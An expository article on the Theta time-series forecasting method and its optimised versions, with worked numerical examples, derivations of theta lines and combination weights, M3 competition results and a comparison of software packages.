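# The Theta method of forecasting and its optimised versions

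## Forecasting a series from its level, trend and season

The Theta method is a statistical procedure for forecasting a single time series, meaning one quantity recorded at regular intervals, such as a firm's monthly sales. Vassilios Assimakopoulos and Konstantinos Nikolopoulos introduced it in *The theta model* (2000). In its usual form, it makes two altered copies of the series, one with the bends removed and one with the bends exaggerated, then forecasts each copy by a simple technique and averages the two results. It drew attention because such a simple method finished ahead of every other entrant in the M3 competition, a forecasting contest whose results were published the same year. In *Models for optimising the theta method* (2016), Fiorucci, Pellegrini and colleagues proposed versions that estimate from the data some of what the original fixed in advance.

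All of these versions use older, simpler tools. Forecasters commonly describe a series by its level (roughly where it stands now), its trend (how fast the level is moving) and its season (a pattern that repeats every year). The tools deal with these one at a time.

### Simple exponential smoothing

Simple exponential smoothing (SES), a method from the 1950s, follows the level and nothing else. Each new observation pulls the level part of the way towards itself:

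ℓ_t = αY_t + (1−α)ℓ_{t−1}

Here Y_t is the value at period t, ℓ_t is the level after Y_t is observed, and α is a smoothing weight between 0 and 1. If the series has n observations, the forecast for h periods ahead is the last level, F_{n+h} = ℓ_n, for every h.

For the series 10, 12, 11, 15, 17, with α = 0.5 and a starting level of 10, the level stays at 10 after the first value and rises to 0.5×12 + 0.5×10 = 11 after the second. It stays at 11 after the third, then rises to 13 and 15 after the last two. SES therefore forecasts 15 for period 6 and every later period.

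That 15 is a weighted average of the past. The latest value, 17, has a weight of 0.5, the 15 before it 0.25, the 11 before that 0.125, and so on back to the starting level. A larger α makes the weights fall faster. At α = 1, SES becomes the naive forecast, which repeats the latest value. In practice, software estimates α and the starting level together by minimising the sum of squared one-step errors, where each error is the new value minus the level one period earlier.

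In the example those errors are 0, 2, 0, 4 and 4. None of them is negative, which is what one would expect if the series is rising and the level is trailing behind it. The size of the problem is easy to work out for a series that climbs by exactly b every period. The SES level settles at a distance of b(1−α)/α below the latest value. The flat forecast then loses another b for every period ahead, so at horizon h it is too low by

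b × (h + (1−α)/α).

Setting α to 1 removes the lag but leaves the hb term, so no choice of α can correct a flat forecast of a trending series. The textbook chapter *Exponential Smoothing* gives a real example, the population of Singapore from 1960 to 2017. The one-year-ahead SES forecasts had an average error about twice that of Holt's method, which follows the trend.

### Drift, Holt's trend and the damped trend

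The simplest remedy is drift: a constant amount b that the forecaster adds for each period ahead. Added to the naive forecast, it gives the random walk with drift, a model in which each value equals the previous one plus b plus random noise:

F_{n+h} = Y_n + hb

This forecast keeps rising or falling along a straight line, even at long horizons. The usual estimate of b is the average change per period, (Y_n − Y_1)/(n−1), which depends only on the first and last observations. For the small series it is (17−10)/4 = 1.75. Nosedal (2016), in *Forecasting*, uses the Dow Jones index in March 1992 to illustrate why the latest value is a better starting point than the average of all past values, which would be too low a forecast after a long rise.

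SES can also have a drift. Its level then moves by b every period in addition to its response to new data, ℓ_t = αY_t + (1−α)(ℓ_{t−1} + b), and its forecast is ℓ_n + hb, again a straight line that continues indefinitely. Hyndman and Billah showed in *Unmasking the Theta Method* (2003) that SES with drift gives the same forecasts as Theta.

A drift stays the same through the whole series. Holt's linear trend method lets the slope change, by smoothing it in the same way as the level:

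ℓ_t = αY_t + (1−α)(ℓ_{t−1} + b_{t−1})

b_t = β(ℓ_t − ℓ_{t−1}) + (1−β)b_{t−1}

F_{n+h} = ℓ_n + hb_n

The second weight, β, governs how quickly the slope responds to recent changes in the level. The forecast still runs along a straight line at long horizons, only now with the most recent slope. That is often too much. Holt's forecasts tend to overshoot, especially far ahead, and according to the textbook chapter *Trend methods* this observation led Gardner and McKenzie to propose the damped trend in 1985. Their method shrinks the slope by a factor φ, between 0 and 1, at every step:

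F_{n+h} = ℓ_n + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h)b_n

The same factor multiplies b_{t−1} in both updating equations. At long horizons the damped forecast flattens out and approaches ℓ_n + b_n φ/(1−φ).

The table shows these methods applied to the five-value series. The Holt and damped rows use α = β = 0.5, a starting level of 10 and a starting slope of zero. The damped row also uses φ = 0.8.

| Method | 1 period ahead | 5 ahead | 10 ahead | Far future |
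|---|---|---|---|---|
| SES | 15.00 | 15.00 | 15.00 | stays at 15.00 |
| Random walk with drift | 18.75 | 25.75 | 34.50 | rises without limit |
| Holt's linear trend | 17.60 | 24.95 | 34.13 | rises without limit |
| Damped trend | 16.86 | 19.93 | 21.36 | approaches 22.05 |

One period ahead, the four forecasts lie within 4 units of each other. Ten periods ahead they are almost 20 apart, and nearly all of that gap comes from how long each method continues the trend. For example, using Singapore population data up to 2007, Holt's method projected more than 8 million people by 2024. *Exponential Smoothing* calls that projection clearly unrealistic, and a damped trend with φ = 0.9 looked the most sensible of the versions it plotted.

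### Differences and the fitted line

The Theta method handles trend in another way, and for that it needs a measure of how much a series bends. First differences are the changes from one period to the next, Y_t − Y_{t−1}. For 10, 12, 11, 15, 17 they are 2, −1, 4, 2. Second differences are the changes in those changes:

(Y_t − Y_{t−1}) − (Y_{t−1} − Y_{t−2}) = Y_t − 2Y_{t−1} + Y_{t−2}

Here the second differences are −3, 5 and −2. A straight series has equal first differences, so all its second differences are zero. Large second differences mean that the series bends sharply at those points, and writers on Theta call this bending "curvature". The method is named after the theta coefficient, which multiplies the second differences.

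The other ingredient is the least-squares line, the straight line A_n + B_n t that makes the sum of squared vertical distances to the data as small as possible. Its slope and intercept are

B_n = Σ(t − t̄)(Y_t − Ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

A_n = Ȳ − B_n(n+1)/2

where Ȳ is the mean of the series and t̄ = (n+1)/2 is the mean of the period numbers. In the example Ȳ = 13 and t̄ = 3, the top sum is 17 and the bottom sum is 10. The slope is therefore 1.7 and the intercept 13 − 5.1 = 7.9. Extended to period 6, the line gives 18.1.

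The slope of 1.7 is close to the drift of 1.75, but the two can differ considerably on longer series, because the fitted line uses every observation and the drift uses only the first and last. The fitted line can also forecast poorly because it starts from its own value in the last period, which may be far from the latest observation. On the Singapore series, whose growth was not steady, the one-year-ahead errors of a fitted line were about six times those of Holt's method.

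### Taking out the season

None of the methods above allows for a yearly pattern. The usual solution, which the Theta method also uses, is to remove the pattern, forecast what remains and then put the pattern back. Classical multiplicative adjustment treats each observation as the product trend × season × remainder. This suits data whose seasonal swings grow in proportion to the level, as they often do in sales figures. If the swings stay the same size while the level changes, an additive version, which adds the three components, fits better.

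A worked example from the University of Houston uses monthly champagne sales, which peak around the year-end holidays. The forecaster first takes a 12-month moving average. Each window includes every calendar month once, so the season cancels out and the average follows the trend. Because a 12-month window has no middle month, the textbook procedure averages two neighbouring windows to centre the result. Dividing each observation by its moving average gives a ratio, and a ratio of 1.25 means the month was 25% above trend. The forecaster then averages the ratios for each calendar month to get twelve seasonal indices, and rescales them so that they average 1.

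Dividing the data by the seasonal indices produces the seasonally adjusted series. If December's index is 1.25, December sales of 250 become 200. If the forecast of the adjusted series for a later December is 208, the forecast in the original units is 208 × 1.25 = 260.

The procedure assumes that the seasonal pattern never changes. If it changes, the indices fit one part of the history and leave visible seasonality in the rest, as the textbook chapter *Time series decomposition* illustrates. From here on, Y_t means the seasonally adjusted series if the original was seasonal.

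### Measuring the error

Comparing methods across thousands of series requires an error measure that does not depend on units, because an error of 50 is trivial for a national population but large for a small shop's weekly orders. Two such measures appear throughout the literature on Theta.

The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) averages this quantity over all forecasts:

200 × |Y − F| / (|Y| + |F|)

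The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) expresses the error as a percentage of the midpoint between the actual value Y and the forecast F. For positive data it runs from 0% to 200%. The word "symmetric" is misleading because the measure penalises a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount. If the actual value is 100, a forecast of 50 scores 66.7% and a forecast of 150 scores 40%, although both miss by 50. A few very bad forecasts can also move the average noticeably.

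sMAPE has several definitions, and Rob Hyndman reported in *Errors on percentage errors*, on R-bloggers, that none of them let him reproduce the published M3 figures. Discrepancies between papers in the second decimal place probably mean little.

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) comes from Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, who objected that percentage measures can become infinite or undefined on quite ordinary data, for example when a series contains zeros. MASE divides each absolute error by the average error that a naive forecast made on the data used for fitting:

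|Y − F| / [ (1/(n−m)) Σ |Y_t − Y_{t−m}| ]

The sum runs from t = m+1 to n. Fiorucci and colleagues set m to the number of periods in a year, so the benchmark for monthly data is the same month a year earlier. Hyndman and Koehler used the previous period (m = 1) throughout their M3 comparison, so MASE values from different papers are not always comparable.

Suppose the sixth value of the small series is 18, so the SES forecast of 15 misses by 3. The average absolute change within the series is (2+1+4+2)/4 = 2.25, so the scaled error is 3/2.25 = 1.33, while the sMAPE term is 200×3/33 = 18.2%. MASE penalises high and low forecasts equally. It penalises errors more heavily in series that changed little in the past, because their divisor is small, so one nearly constant series can have a large effect on an average. A method can score above 1 and still beat the naive forecast, because the divisor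 measures naive errors within the known data, and forecasting several years ahead is harder. On the yearly M3 series, Fiorucci and colleagues calculate a MASE of 3.17 for the naive forecast itself.

### The M3 data

Most of the evidence on Theta and the methods derived from it comes from the 3,003 series of the M3 competition. The organisers gave entrants the earlier part of each series, withheld the final values and scored the forecasts against them. The lengths below come from the organisers' paper, as reproduced by OpenML (2024).

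| Frequency | Series | Periods to forecast | Minimum length | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 645 | 6 | 14 | 19 |
| Quarterly | 756 | 8 | 16 | 44 |
| Monthly | 1,428 | 18 | 48 | 115 |
| Other | 174 | 8 | 60 | 63 |

All values are positive. The International Institute of Forecasters counts 828 series on single firms or products ("micro" data), 731 on the wider economy, 519 on industries, 413 on populations, 308 on finance and 204 on other subjects. The mix varies with frequency, with population series making up 245 of the 645 yearly series but only 111 of the 1,428 monthly ones. Fiorucci and colleagues classed 555 of the quarterly series and 780 of the monthly ones as seasonal, using a statistical test at the 90% confidence level.

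Many short histories and the heavy weight of monthly data affect every result drawn from this collection. With only 19 yearly observations, a complicated model is hard to estimate. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, describe exponential smoothing and other simple approaches as robust and less prone to overfitting (mistaking noise for pattern). An average over all individual forecasts counts each monthly series 18 times and each yearly series 6 times, so the monthly series, just under half of the collection, supply 69% of the errors in the overall score.

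The share of these series found to have a trend depends on the method used to detect it. Gardner and McKenzie (2011), in *Why the damped trend works*, fitted the damped trend method to all 3,003 and recorded which special case the best-fitting parameters gave. About 99% of the series had some drift or trend, and fewer than 1% reduced to plain SES. Damping, which makes a trend fade, appeared in 84% of the series with one way of choosing starting values and in 70% with another. But they minimised squared error on the fitting data with no penalty for extra parameters, and under that rule a trend term is almost always included, even if its effect is tiny. Fiorucci and colleagues classified the same series with an automatic procedure that does penalise extra parameters, and found a trend in 1,633 of them, or 54%. The share ranged from 49% of the monthly series to 65% of the "other" group.

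## Theta lines: the same series with less or more curvature

Theta lines are the altered copies that the Theta method makes of the seasonally adjusted series. Assimakopoulos and Nikolopoulos, in *The theta model*, defined them by multiplying every second difference of the data by the theta coefficient, θ:

Z_t − 2Z_{t−1} + Z_{t−2} = θ(Y_t − 2Y_{t−1} + Y_{t−2}), for t = 3, …, n

Here Z_t is the theta line, written Z_t(θ) where the coefficient matters. The definition gives n−2 equations for n unknown values, so two values remain free. Once the forecaster picks Z_1 and Z_2, the equation gives each later value in turn. The original rule, as Fiorucci and colleagues describe it, is to pick the pair that minimises Σ(Y_t − Z_t)², which keeps the theta line as close as possible to the data.

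The starting values have a large effect. For the series 10, 12, 11, 15, 17 and θ = 2, the new second differences must be −6, 10 and −4, twice those of the data. Starting from the data's first two values gives 10, 12, 8, 14, 16. This series has the required second differences, but its mean is 12 instead of 13 and its fitted slope is 1.4 instead of 1.7. The least-squares starting values are 10.4 and 12.7. The third value is then 2×12.7 − 10.4 − 6 = 9.0, and repeating the step with 10 and −4 gives 15.3 and 17.6. This version has the same mean and slope as the data.

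### The closed form

In practice, nobody needs to search for those starting values. In *Unmasking the Theta Method*, Hyndman and Billah complained that the original description was difficult to understand and took several pages of algebra, and they gave a much shorter derivation.

By definition, Z_t and θY_t have the same second differences. Their difference therefore has second differences of zero, which makes it a straight line:

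Z_t = θY_t + a + bt

The constants a and b take the place of the two free starting values. Putting this expression into the least-squares rule, the quantity to minimise becomes

Σ[(1−θ)Y_t − a − bt]²

This is an ordinary regression of (1−θ)Y_t on time. Multiplying a series by a constant multiplies its fitted intercept and slope by the same constant, so a = (1−θ)A_n and b = (1−θ)B_n. The result is

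Z_t(θ) = θY_t + (1−θ)(A_n + B_n t)

Some presentations look different but describe the same lines. *The Theta Method* (2020), a set of lecture slides on financial forecasting, and *Nowcasting of COVID-19 confirmed cases* (2020), a review of methods for predicting epidemics, both use t−1 as the time variable, so at θ = 0 their intercept is the height of the fitted line in period 1 (9.6 in the example) instead of 7.9. Dimitrios Thomakos's passage on Theta in the survey by Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues uses a more general formula, in which another trend function can replace the fitted line.

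It helps to separate the fitted line from what is left over. If e_t = Y_t − (A_n + B_n t) is the regression residual, the closed form becomes

Z_t(θ) = A_n + B_n t + θe_t

So θ multiplies the distance of every point from the fitted line. In the example, the line's values are 9.6, 11.3, 13.0, 14.7 and 16.4, and the residuals are 0.4, 0.7, −2.0, 0.3 and 0.6.

It follows from this version that theta lines keep the mean and slope of the data. Least-squares residuals satisfy Σe_t = 0 and Σte_t = 0, because otherwise shifting or tilting the line would reduce the squared error. Multiplying the residuals by θ leaves both sums at zero. The mean of Z_t(θ) is therefore the mean of the fitted line, which is Ȳ, and regressing Z_t(θ) on time gives the same A_n and B_n for any θ. The slope here is the least-squares slope, but the average change between the first and last values does vary with θ, from 1.75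 in the data to 1.80 at θ = 2.

Changing θ also changes the spread of the values. In the example, the squared deviations from the mean add up to 34, of which the trend accounts for 28.9 and the residuals for 5.1. At θ = 2 the residual part is four times as large, so the total becomes 28.9 + 20.4 = 49.3.

A_n and B_n depend on all n observations, so a new observation can change a theta line's past values. For example, a sixth observation of 24 would change the slope of the fitted line and move the first value of Z(2) from 10.4 to 11.5.

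### What different values of θ do

The table gives theta lines for the small series.

| θ | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 | Second differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 9.20 | 10.60 | 15.00 | 14.40 | 15.80 | 3, −5, 2 |
| 0 | 9.60 | 11.30 | 13.00 | 14.70 | 16.40 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.5 | 9.80 | 11.65 | 12.00 | 14.85 | 16.70 | −1.5, 2.5, −1 |
| 1 | 10.00 | 12.00 | 11.00 | 15.00 | 17.00 | −3, 5, −2 |
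| 2 | 10.40 | 12.70 | 9.00 | 15.30 | 17.60 | −6, 10, −4 |

At θ = 0 the theta line is the fitted line, and at θ = 1 it is the original data. Between 0 and 1, every point moves part of the way towards the fitted line, whereas a moving average would blend each value with its neighbours. At θ = 0.5, the dip in period 3 shrinks from 2 below the line to 1 below it but keeps its position and shape.

When θ is above 1, the points move away from the line. At θ = 2, each point is twice as far from the line as in the original series, so the dip reaches 9.0, which is 4 below the line.

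A negative θ flips the series about the fitted line, so the dip becomes a peak. At θ = −1 the result is an exact mirror image of the data, and other negative values also stretch or shrink that image. Spiliotis, Assimakopoulos and Nikolopoulos (2019), in *Forecasting with a hybrid method utilizing data smoothing*, set negative values aside as of no interest for their purposes, but other researchers have tried them for an additional line.

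The coefficient θ multiplies every departure from the fitted straight line, whether it lasts one period or twenty years. According to *The theta model*, a low θ gives a better approximation of the long-term behaviour of the data and a high θ augments its short-term features. That is a fair description when a series jumps around a steady trend, but not when the trend itself curves. The series 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 curves smoothly upward with no short-term fluctuations. Its fitted line is −1, 5, 11, 17, 23 and its Z(2) is 3, 3, 7, 15, 27, which is the same kind of curve bent twice as sharply, so the high θ has exaggerated a long-term feature.

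### The weights that rebuild the data

The method forecasts theta lines separately and then combines the forecasts, which raises the question of what weights to use. One natural requirement is that the same weights, applied to the theta lines themselves, should give back the original series. With weight ω on the line with coefficient θ1, and 1−ω on the line with coefficient θ2, the combination is

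X_t = ωZ_t(θ1) + (1−ω)Z_t(θ2) = A_n + B_n t + [ωθ1 + (1−ω)θ2]e_t

The fitted line comes through unchanged because it is part of both theta lines. The combination is itself a theta line, and its coefficient is the weighted average of θ1 and θ2. To reproduce Y_t = A_n + B_n t + e_t in every period, that average must equal 1:

ωθ1 + (1−ω)θ2 = 1, and hence ω = (θ2−1)/(θ2−θ1)

The weight is also unique unless the series is perfectly straight. Subtracting Y_t from X_t leaves [ωθ1 + (1−ω)θ2 − 1]e_t. If at least one residual is nonzero, this difference is zero in every period only if the bracket is zero, and when θ1 and θ2 differ, only one ω makes it zero. If the series is perfectly straight, all its theta lines coincide, so any weight works.

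*The Optimised Theta Method* (Fioruci, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2015), an earlier paper by most of the team behind the 2016 models, attaches the condition θ1 ≤ 1 ≤ θ2 to this result. The algebra works without it. For example, coefficients of 2 and 3 give weights of 2 and −1, and in period 3 of the example 2×9.0 − 7.0 = 11, the original value. The condition only keeps both weights between 0 and 1, so that the combination is an ordinary weighted average.

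For the pair 0 and 2, the formula gives ω = (2−1)/(2−0) = 1/2. The straight line has none of the original curvature and Z(2) has twice as much, so their average has the original amount. In period 3, for example, the average of 13.0 and 9.0 is 11. Equal weights also work for any other pair equally far from 1, such as −1 and 3 or 0.5 and 1.5. The requirement therefore explains why 0 and 2 get equal weights, but not why those values were chosen. Fiorucci and colleagues call them ad hoc.

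If one line is straight (θ1 = 0) and the other has θ2 = θ, the weights simplify to 1−1/θ on the straight line and 1/θ on the other. For example, when θ = 4, the second line's bends are four times their original size, so a weight of one quarter restores them, and the straight line gets the remaining three quarters.

A wrong weight does limited and predictable damage. If the forecaster uses ω+δ instead of ω, the error of the reconstruction is

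Y_t − X_t = δ(θ2−θ1)e_t

With weights of 60% and 40% on Z(0) and Z(2), δ is 0.1 and the error is one fifth of each residual, so it grows with the data's distance from the fitted line. In period 3, the combination gives 0.6×13.0 + 0.4×9.0 = 11.4 instead of 11. The reconstructed series is the theta line with θ = 0.8, so it keeps the mean and slope of the data.

The rebuilding weights recover the past, but they may not produce the most accurate forecasts. Fioruci and colleagues describe them only as a better starting point. Petropoulos and Nikolopoulos (2013), in *Optimizing Theta Model for Monthly Data*, tested other weights on the 1,428 monthly M3 series, choosing them for each series by how well they predicted 12 observations held back from fitting. When the weights could range only from 45% to 55%, the average sMAPE fell from 13.85% to 13.65%. When they could move further from equal, from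 30% to 70%, it rose to 14.00%. The gain from the narrower range is small and probably overstated, since the paper compares four ranges on the same forecasts and this was the best of them.

### Does the decomposition extract extra information?

Papers on Theta often make a stronger claim for the decomposition. Fioruci and colleagues credit it with "exploiting more information in the data" than a forecaster can usually capture by extrapolating the original series. The 2016 paper repeats the sentence without the word "more".

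A theta line contains no information beyond what is in the data, because its formula uses only the data, a straight line fitted to the data, and a number the forecaster chose. The original series can be recovered from any theta line except the one with θ = 0. For example, fitting a straight line to the Z(2) values 10.4, 12.7, 9.0, 15.3, 17.6 gives 7.9 + 1.7t, the same line as for the original data, and halving each point's distance from that line returns the original series 10, 12, 11, 15, 17. Z(0) contains less information than the data because it keeps only the intercept and slope of the line fitted to the n observations.

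Splitting the series does not by itself improve a forecast. SES with a fixed α, started at the first value of the series, is linear, so its forecast for a weighted sum of series is the same weighted sum of their forecasts. With α = 0.5, SES forecasts 14.81 for the straight line and 15.19 for Z(2). The average is 15.00, which is also the SES forecast for the original series. The split makes no difference with any other linear method, provided that the forecaster applies it identically to both lines and combines the forecasts with the weights that rebuild the original series.

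Any gain must therefore come from forecasting the lines differently. The classical method extends Z(0) along its own slope, to 18.1 in period 6, and uses SES only for Z(2). With the same α, the average becomes 16.65. Changing the curvature can also change the fitted smoothing weight when software estimates α from Z(2) instead of from the data. For the small series, with the level again starting at the first value, α = 1 minimises the squared one-step errors for the data, while about 0.68 minimises them for Z(2), whose deeper dip increases the errors from following the latest value all the way. Five observations are far too few for either estimate to mean much.

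Averaging the regression forecast with an SES forecast of Z(2) gives a different result from averaging it with an SES forecast of the original series. With α = 1, the forecast for period 6 is (18.1 + 17.6)/2 = 17.85 using Z(2) and (18.1 + 17)/2 = 17.55 using the original series. Fiorucci and colleagues cite the long record of forecast combinations in support of Theta, but that record would support averaging without theta lines just as well.

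The gap of 0.3 is half the last residual. A regression forecast starts from the fitted line, so a plain average pulls the forecast halfway back to that line. Z(2) doubles the last observation's distance from the line and Z(0) removes it, so averaging the two keeps the full distance. The difference could be large for a series that has recently moved well away from its old trend. The decomposition gains this advantage over a plain average from its weights, without any new information.

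The inventors themselves reason mostly about matching tools to components. As Petropoulos and Nikolopoulos explain it, each theta line holds a different amount of information about short-term and long-term behaviour. A regression line suits the long-term features of Z(0), and SES suits the short-term features of Z(2). Spiliotis and colleagues, who include both inventors, say that the curved line mainly sets the level of the final forecast and the straight line makes it drift. They also cite earlier work by Assimakopoulos for the view that forecasts are robust only if the straight line is included.

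In *The θ-legacy*, Nikolopoulos and Thomakos emphasise freedom of choice more. Nikolopoulos recalls there that the attraction was being able to create many new series from one, forecast each by any method and combine the results in any way. He also thinks that *Unmasking the Theta Method* did not do the idea justice. The algebra above does not undermine this flexibility, because a forecaster who uses different methods for different lines can get results that none of those methods would give if applied alone to the original data.

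The matching argument is weaker for the particular pair the inventors chose. SES suits a series without a trend, and Z(2) has the same fitted slope as the data. Once the equal weights are applied, Z(2) contributes

½Z_t(2) = ½(A_n + B_n t) + e_t

With its weight of one half, the theta = 2 line contributes all of the residual and half of the trend line. SES forecasts are flat, so this half of the trend stops at the end of the data. Only the other half, which comes from the straight line, continues into the forecast.

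## The classical Theta method step by step

In the classical method, the forecaster tests the data for seasonality, removes any that the test finds, splits the adjusted series into the theta lines Z(0) and Z(2), forecasts each line, averages the two forecasts and restores the seasonality. Petropoulos, in *Reflections from the Next Generation of Forecasters*, describes the choices behind this fixed routine as ad hoc decisions and simplifications. These choices include the type of seasonal adjustment, the number of lines, the theta values 0 and 2, the technique for forecasting each line and the equal weights.

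### Testing for a season

A series with a yearly pattern resembles itself one year earlier, and the test measures that resemblance with an autocorrelation. If x_t stands for the original, unadjusted observations and x̄ for their mean, the autocorrelation at lag k is

r_k = Σ(x_t − x̄)(x_{t−k} − x̄) / Σ(x_t − x̄)²

The top sum runs from t = k+1 to n and the bottom sum covers all n observations. For a season of m periods (12 for monthly data, 4 for quarterly), the series counts as seasonal if

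|r_m| > 1.645 × √[(1 + 2(r_1² + … + r_{m−1}²)) / n]

The square root is the approximate standard error of r_m, assuming the true autocorrelation is zero from lag m onwards. A standard normal variable lies more than 1.645 from zero 10% of the time, so the test has a 90% confidence level, and about one non-seasonal series in ten should pass it by chance. With 120 months of data and no autocorrelation at the shorter lags, r_12 has to exceed 0.15. Because the formula uses the absolute value, a strongly negative r_12 also passes, although a stable yearly pattern would make r_12 positive.

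Small details of this test affect which series get adjusted. Fiorucci and colleagues exactly matched the numbers of seasonal series in an earlier Theta paper by rounding the critical value to 1.64. They also believe the M3 organisers used a stricter 95% level when adjusting data for other methods.

A more serious weakness, which the same paper mentions in a footnote, is that the test arguably works badly on series with a unit root, such as a random walk. Shocks to these series never fade, so the autocorrelations die away slowly and r_12 can be large without any seasonality. A steady trend has a similar effect. For 120 months of exactly linear growth, r_12 is 0.70 and the cut-off is 0.62, so the test wrongly classes the series as seasonal.

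The test can also miss real seasonality. For 48 months of straight-line growth, r_12 is 0.28 and the cut-off rises to 0.77 because the autocorrelations at lags 1 to 11 are large. The test would miss a modest seasonal pattern added to that line, and the pattern would stay in the data that the method treats as seasonally adjusted.

Wrongly detecting seasonality often does less harm than missing it. The centred moving average of a straight line is the line itself, so all twelve seasonal indices are 1 and the adjustment changes nothing. On a noisy series, however, the indices absorb some of the noise and the forecasts then repeat it every year.

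### Removing the season

If the series passes the test, the forecaster adjusts it by classical multiplicative decomposition. If it fails, the method uses the original data.

The fixed indices cause errors when the seasonal pattern changes. Suppose December sales were 10% above trend at the start of the data and have risen steadily to 40% above it. The December index will be about 1.25. Dividing by it leaves the first December 12% below trend and the latest one 12% above. If the pattern stays at its new strength, the fixed index alone will make the forecast for next December about 11% too low.

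If the data end in December, a second error may occur. SES responds to a leftover seasonal peak as it would to a rise in the level, so it carries part of that 12% excess into every month's forecast.

Even when the seasonal pattern is stable, a short history gives noisy seasonal indices. Petropoulos and Nikolopoulos tried three alternatives based on shrinkage, which pulls the estimated indices towards 1. On the monthly M3 series, the best of them lowered the sMAPE from 13.85% to 13.78%. All three helped, but by so little that classical decomposition seems an acceptable default for these series.

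### Forecasting the two lines

Z(0) is the fitted line, so its forecast just extends that line:

Forecast of Z(0) = A_n + B_n(n+h)

For the series 10, 12, 11, 15, 17, the line 7.9 + 1.7t is 18.1 in period 6, 19.8 in period 7 and 21.5 in period 8.

SES forecasts the other line, using the values of Z(2) in place of the data.

The Z(2) values are 10.4, 12.7, 9.0, 15.3 and 17.6. With α = 0.5 and a starting level of 10.4, the level stays at 10.4 after the first value and then moves to 11.55, 10.275, 12.788 and 15.194. The forecast of Z(2) for every future period is the last level, ℓ_n = 15.194.

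The starting level of 10.4 is simply the first value of Z(2), as in Hyndman and Billah's *Unmasking the Theta Method*. In practice, a program estimates both α and the starting level from Z(2), and Fiorucci and colleagues start the search for α at 0.5.

Changing α moves the final forecast up or down by the same amount at every horizon. For the small series, the forecast for period 6 is 16.65 with α = 0.5 and 17.21 with α = 0.68, roughly the value that minimises the squared errors.

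Petropoulos and Nikolopoulos tested whether the usual way of choosing α, which minimises squared errors, could be improved. It gave an sMAPE of 13.85% on the monthly M3 data. Minimising percentage errors instead raised this to between 14.81% and 15.77%. Keeping the usual method but restricting α to between 0.1 and 0.9 gave 13.82%, and cutting every estimated α by 30% gave 13.80%. They chose these two adjustments by their results on the test data, so even these small gains may not carry over to other series.

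### Averaging the forecasts and restoring the season

The forecast of the adjusted series gives each line a weight of one half:

F_{n+h} = ½[A_n + B_n(n+h)] + ½ℓ_n

If the original data were seasonal, the forecaster multiplies each forecast F by the index for its part of the year. Suppose the small series is half-yearly, with an index of 0.9 for odd periods and 1.1 for even ones. The unadjusted data would then be 9.0, 13.2, 9.9, 16.5 and 15.3.

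| Period | Forecast of Z(0) | Forecast of Z(2) | Average | With season restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18.10 | 15.19 | 16.65 | 18.31 |
| 7 | 19.80 | 15.19 | 17.50 | 15.75 |
| 8 | 21.50 | 15.19 | 18.35 | 20.18 |

The averages rise by 0.85 a period, half the fitted slope of 1.7. Despite this rise, the forecast for period 6 is slightly below the latest adjusted value of 17, because SES with α = 0.5 only partly reflects the last two increases.

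Because the method fits a single straight line, it cannot detect that a trend has turned. The series 10, 14, 18, 16, 14 rises by 4 twice and then falls by 2 twice, but its fitted slope is still +1. With the same α and the same rule for the starting level, the method forecasts 15.72, 16.22 and 16.72 for the next three periods, a rise of 0.5 each time. SES on Z(2) reacts to the fall, but it can only lower the starting point of the forecasts. Their direction comes from the fitted line, which gives the early rise as much weight as the recent fall.

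Trends that keep bending in one direction cause a related problem. Spiliotis and colleagues fitted classical Theta to 88 observations of an exponentially growing series and forecast the next 12. The method could barely follow the growth, and no choice of θ fixed this, because a larger θ makes the line of forecasts steeper but still straight.

The classical method does not test whether a series has a trend. It always assumes one, according to the RDocumentation page for the R package tsutils, which does include a test. In a series that only fluctuates around a constant level, the fitted slope is rarely exactly zero, and half of that accidental slope goes into the forecasts.

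### What the inventors entered in M3

The inventors of the Theta method used the simple routine above only for the 1,428 monthly series in the M3 competition. For the yearly, quarterly and "other" series, they used different theta coefficients and different techniques for extending the lines, according to Fiorucci and colleagues, who cite a later paper by the inventors and others. Many papers nevertheless present the simple routine as the method that won the competition. Fioruci and colleagues, for example, credit the two lines and equal weights with the best performance in the contest.

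That explains why later attempts to reproduce the M3 results differ from the published figures at those frequencies. A researcher who runs the two-line version on all 3,003 series is testing a different method on more than half of them. The difference matters less for the overall score because the monthly series have the most weight in it.

It also affects an old argument about whether Theta is a special case of SES with drift. Nikolopoulos, Assimakopoulos and colleagues examined this question in a 2012 conference chapter, also titled *The theta model*. They reported that Theta did better than SES with drift by 0.30% on the quarterly M3 series and 0.36% on the "other" series, presumably in percentage points of sMAPE. But the M3 entry did not use the two-line version for either group. If their Theta figures are those of the competition entry, the gaps reflect the other settings and are not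 evidence that the two-line version differs from SES with drift.

The monthly series allow a fair check. Fiorucci and colleagues obtained an sMAPE of 13.83% with the classical method, against the published 13.85%, and attribute the difference to software and to how each program estimates α and the starting level. Their own results support this explanation, since two other forms of the method that they programmed, which should give identical forecasts, scored 13.85% and 13.87%. The parameter search alone therefore changed the result by up to 0.04 points, twice the difference from the published figure. For monthly data, at least, the routine described here is almost certainly the one the inventors entered.

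### What software computes under the name Theta

Current packages implement the same general idea but differ in the details. The table compares the standard Theta function in five of them, the first two for R and the others for Python.

| Package | When it adjusts for a season | Type of adjustment | Values of θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| forecast | original test, with more than two years of data | multiplicative | 2 |
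| fable | original test, with more than two years of data | multiplicative by default, or additive | 2 |
| statsmodels | modified test, which the user can switch off | chosen automatically, or set by the user | 1 or more, including infinity; default 2 |
| StatsForecast | original test | multiplicative or additive | 2; separate models estimate θ |
| Darts | always, if the user supplies a period; otherwise it looks for one | multiplicative by default, additive or none | any except 0; default 2 |

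The forecast package follows the original seasonal steps most closely. Hyndman's code, in *R/theta.R*, uses the same test and only multiplicative adjustment. If any seasonal index is close to zero, which would make the division unstable, the code issues a warning and continues without seasonal adjustment. Users who want other values of θ need a separate package, forecTheta.

In fable, Hyndman and O'Hara-Wild keep multiplicative adjustment as the default because the original method always used it. Their example with eight Australian clothing-retail series suggests that the choice deserves thought. For each series, the two types of adjustment were compared on the data used for fitting, and the larger root mean squared error exceeded the smaller by 20% to 99%. The multiplicative version appears to have the smaller error in all eight.

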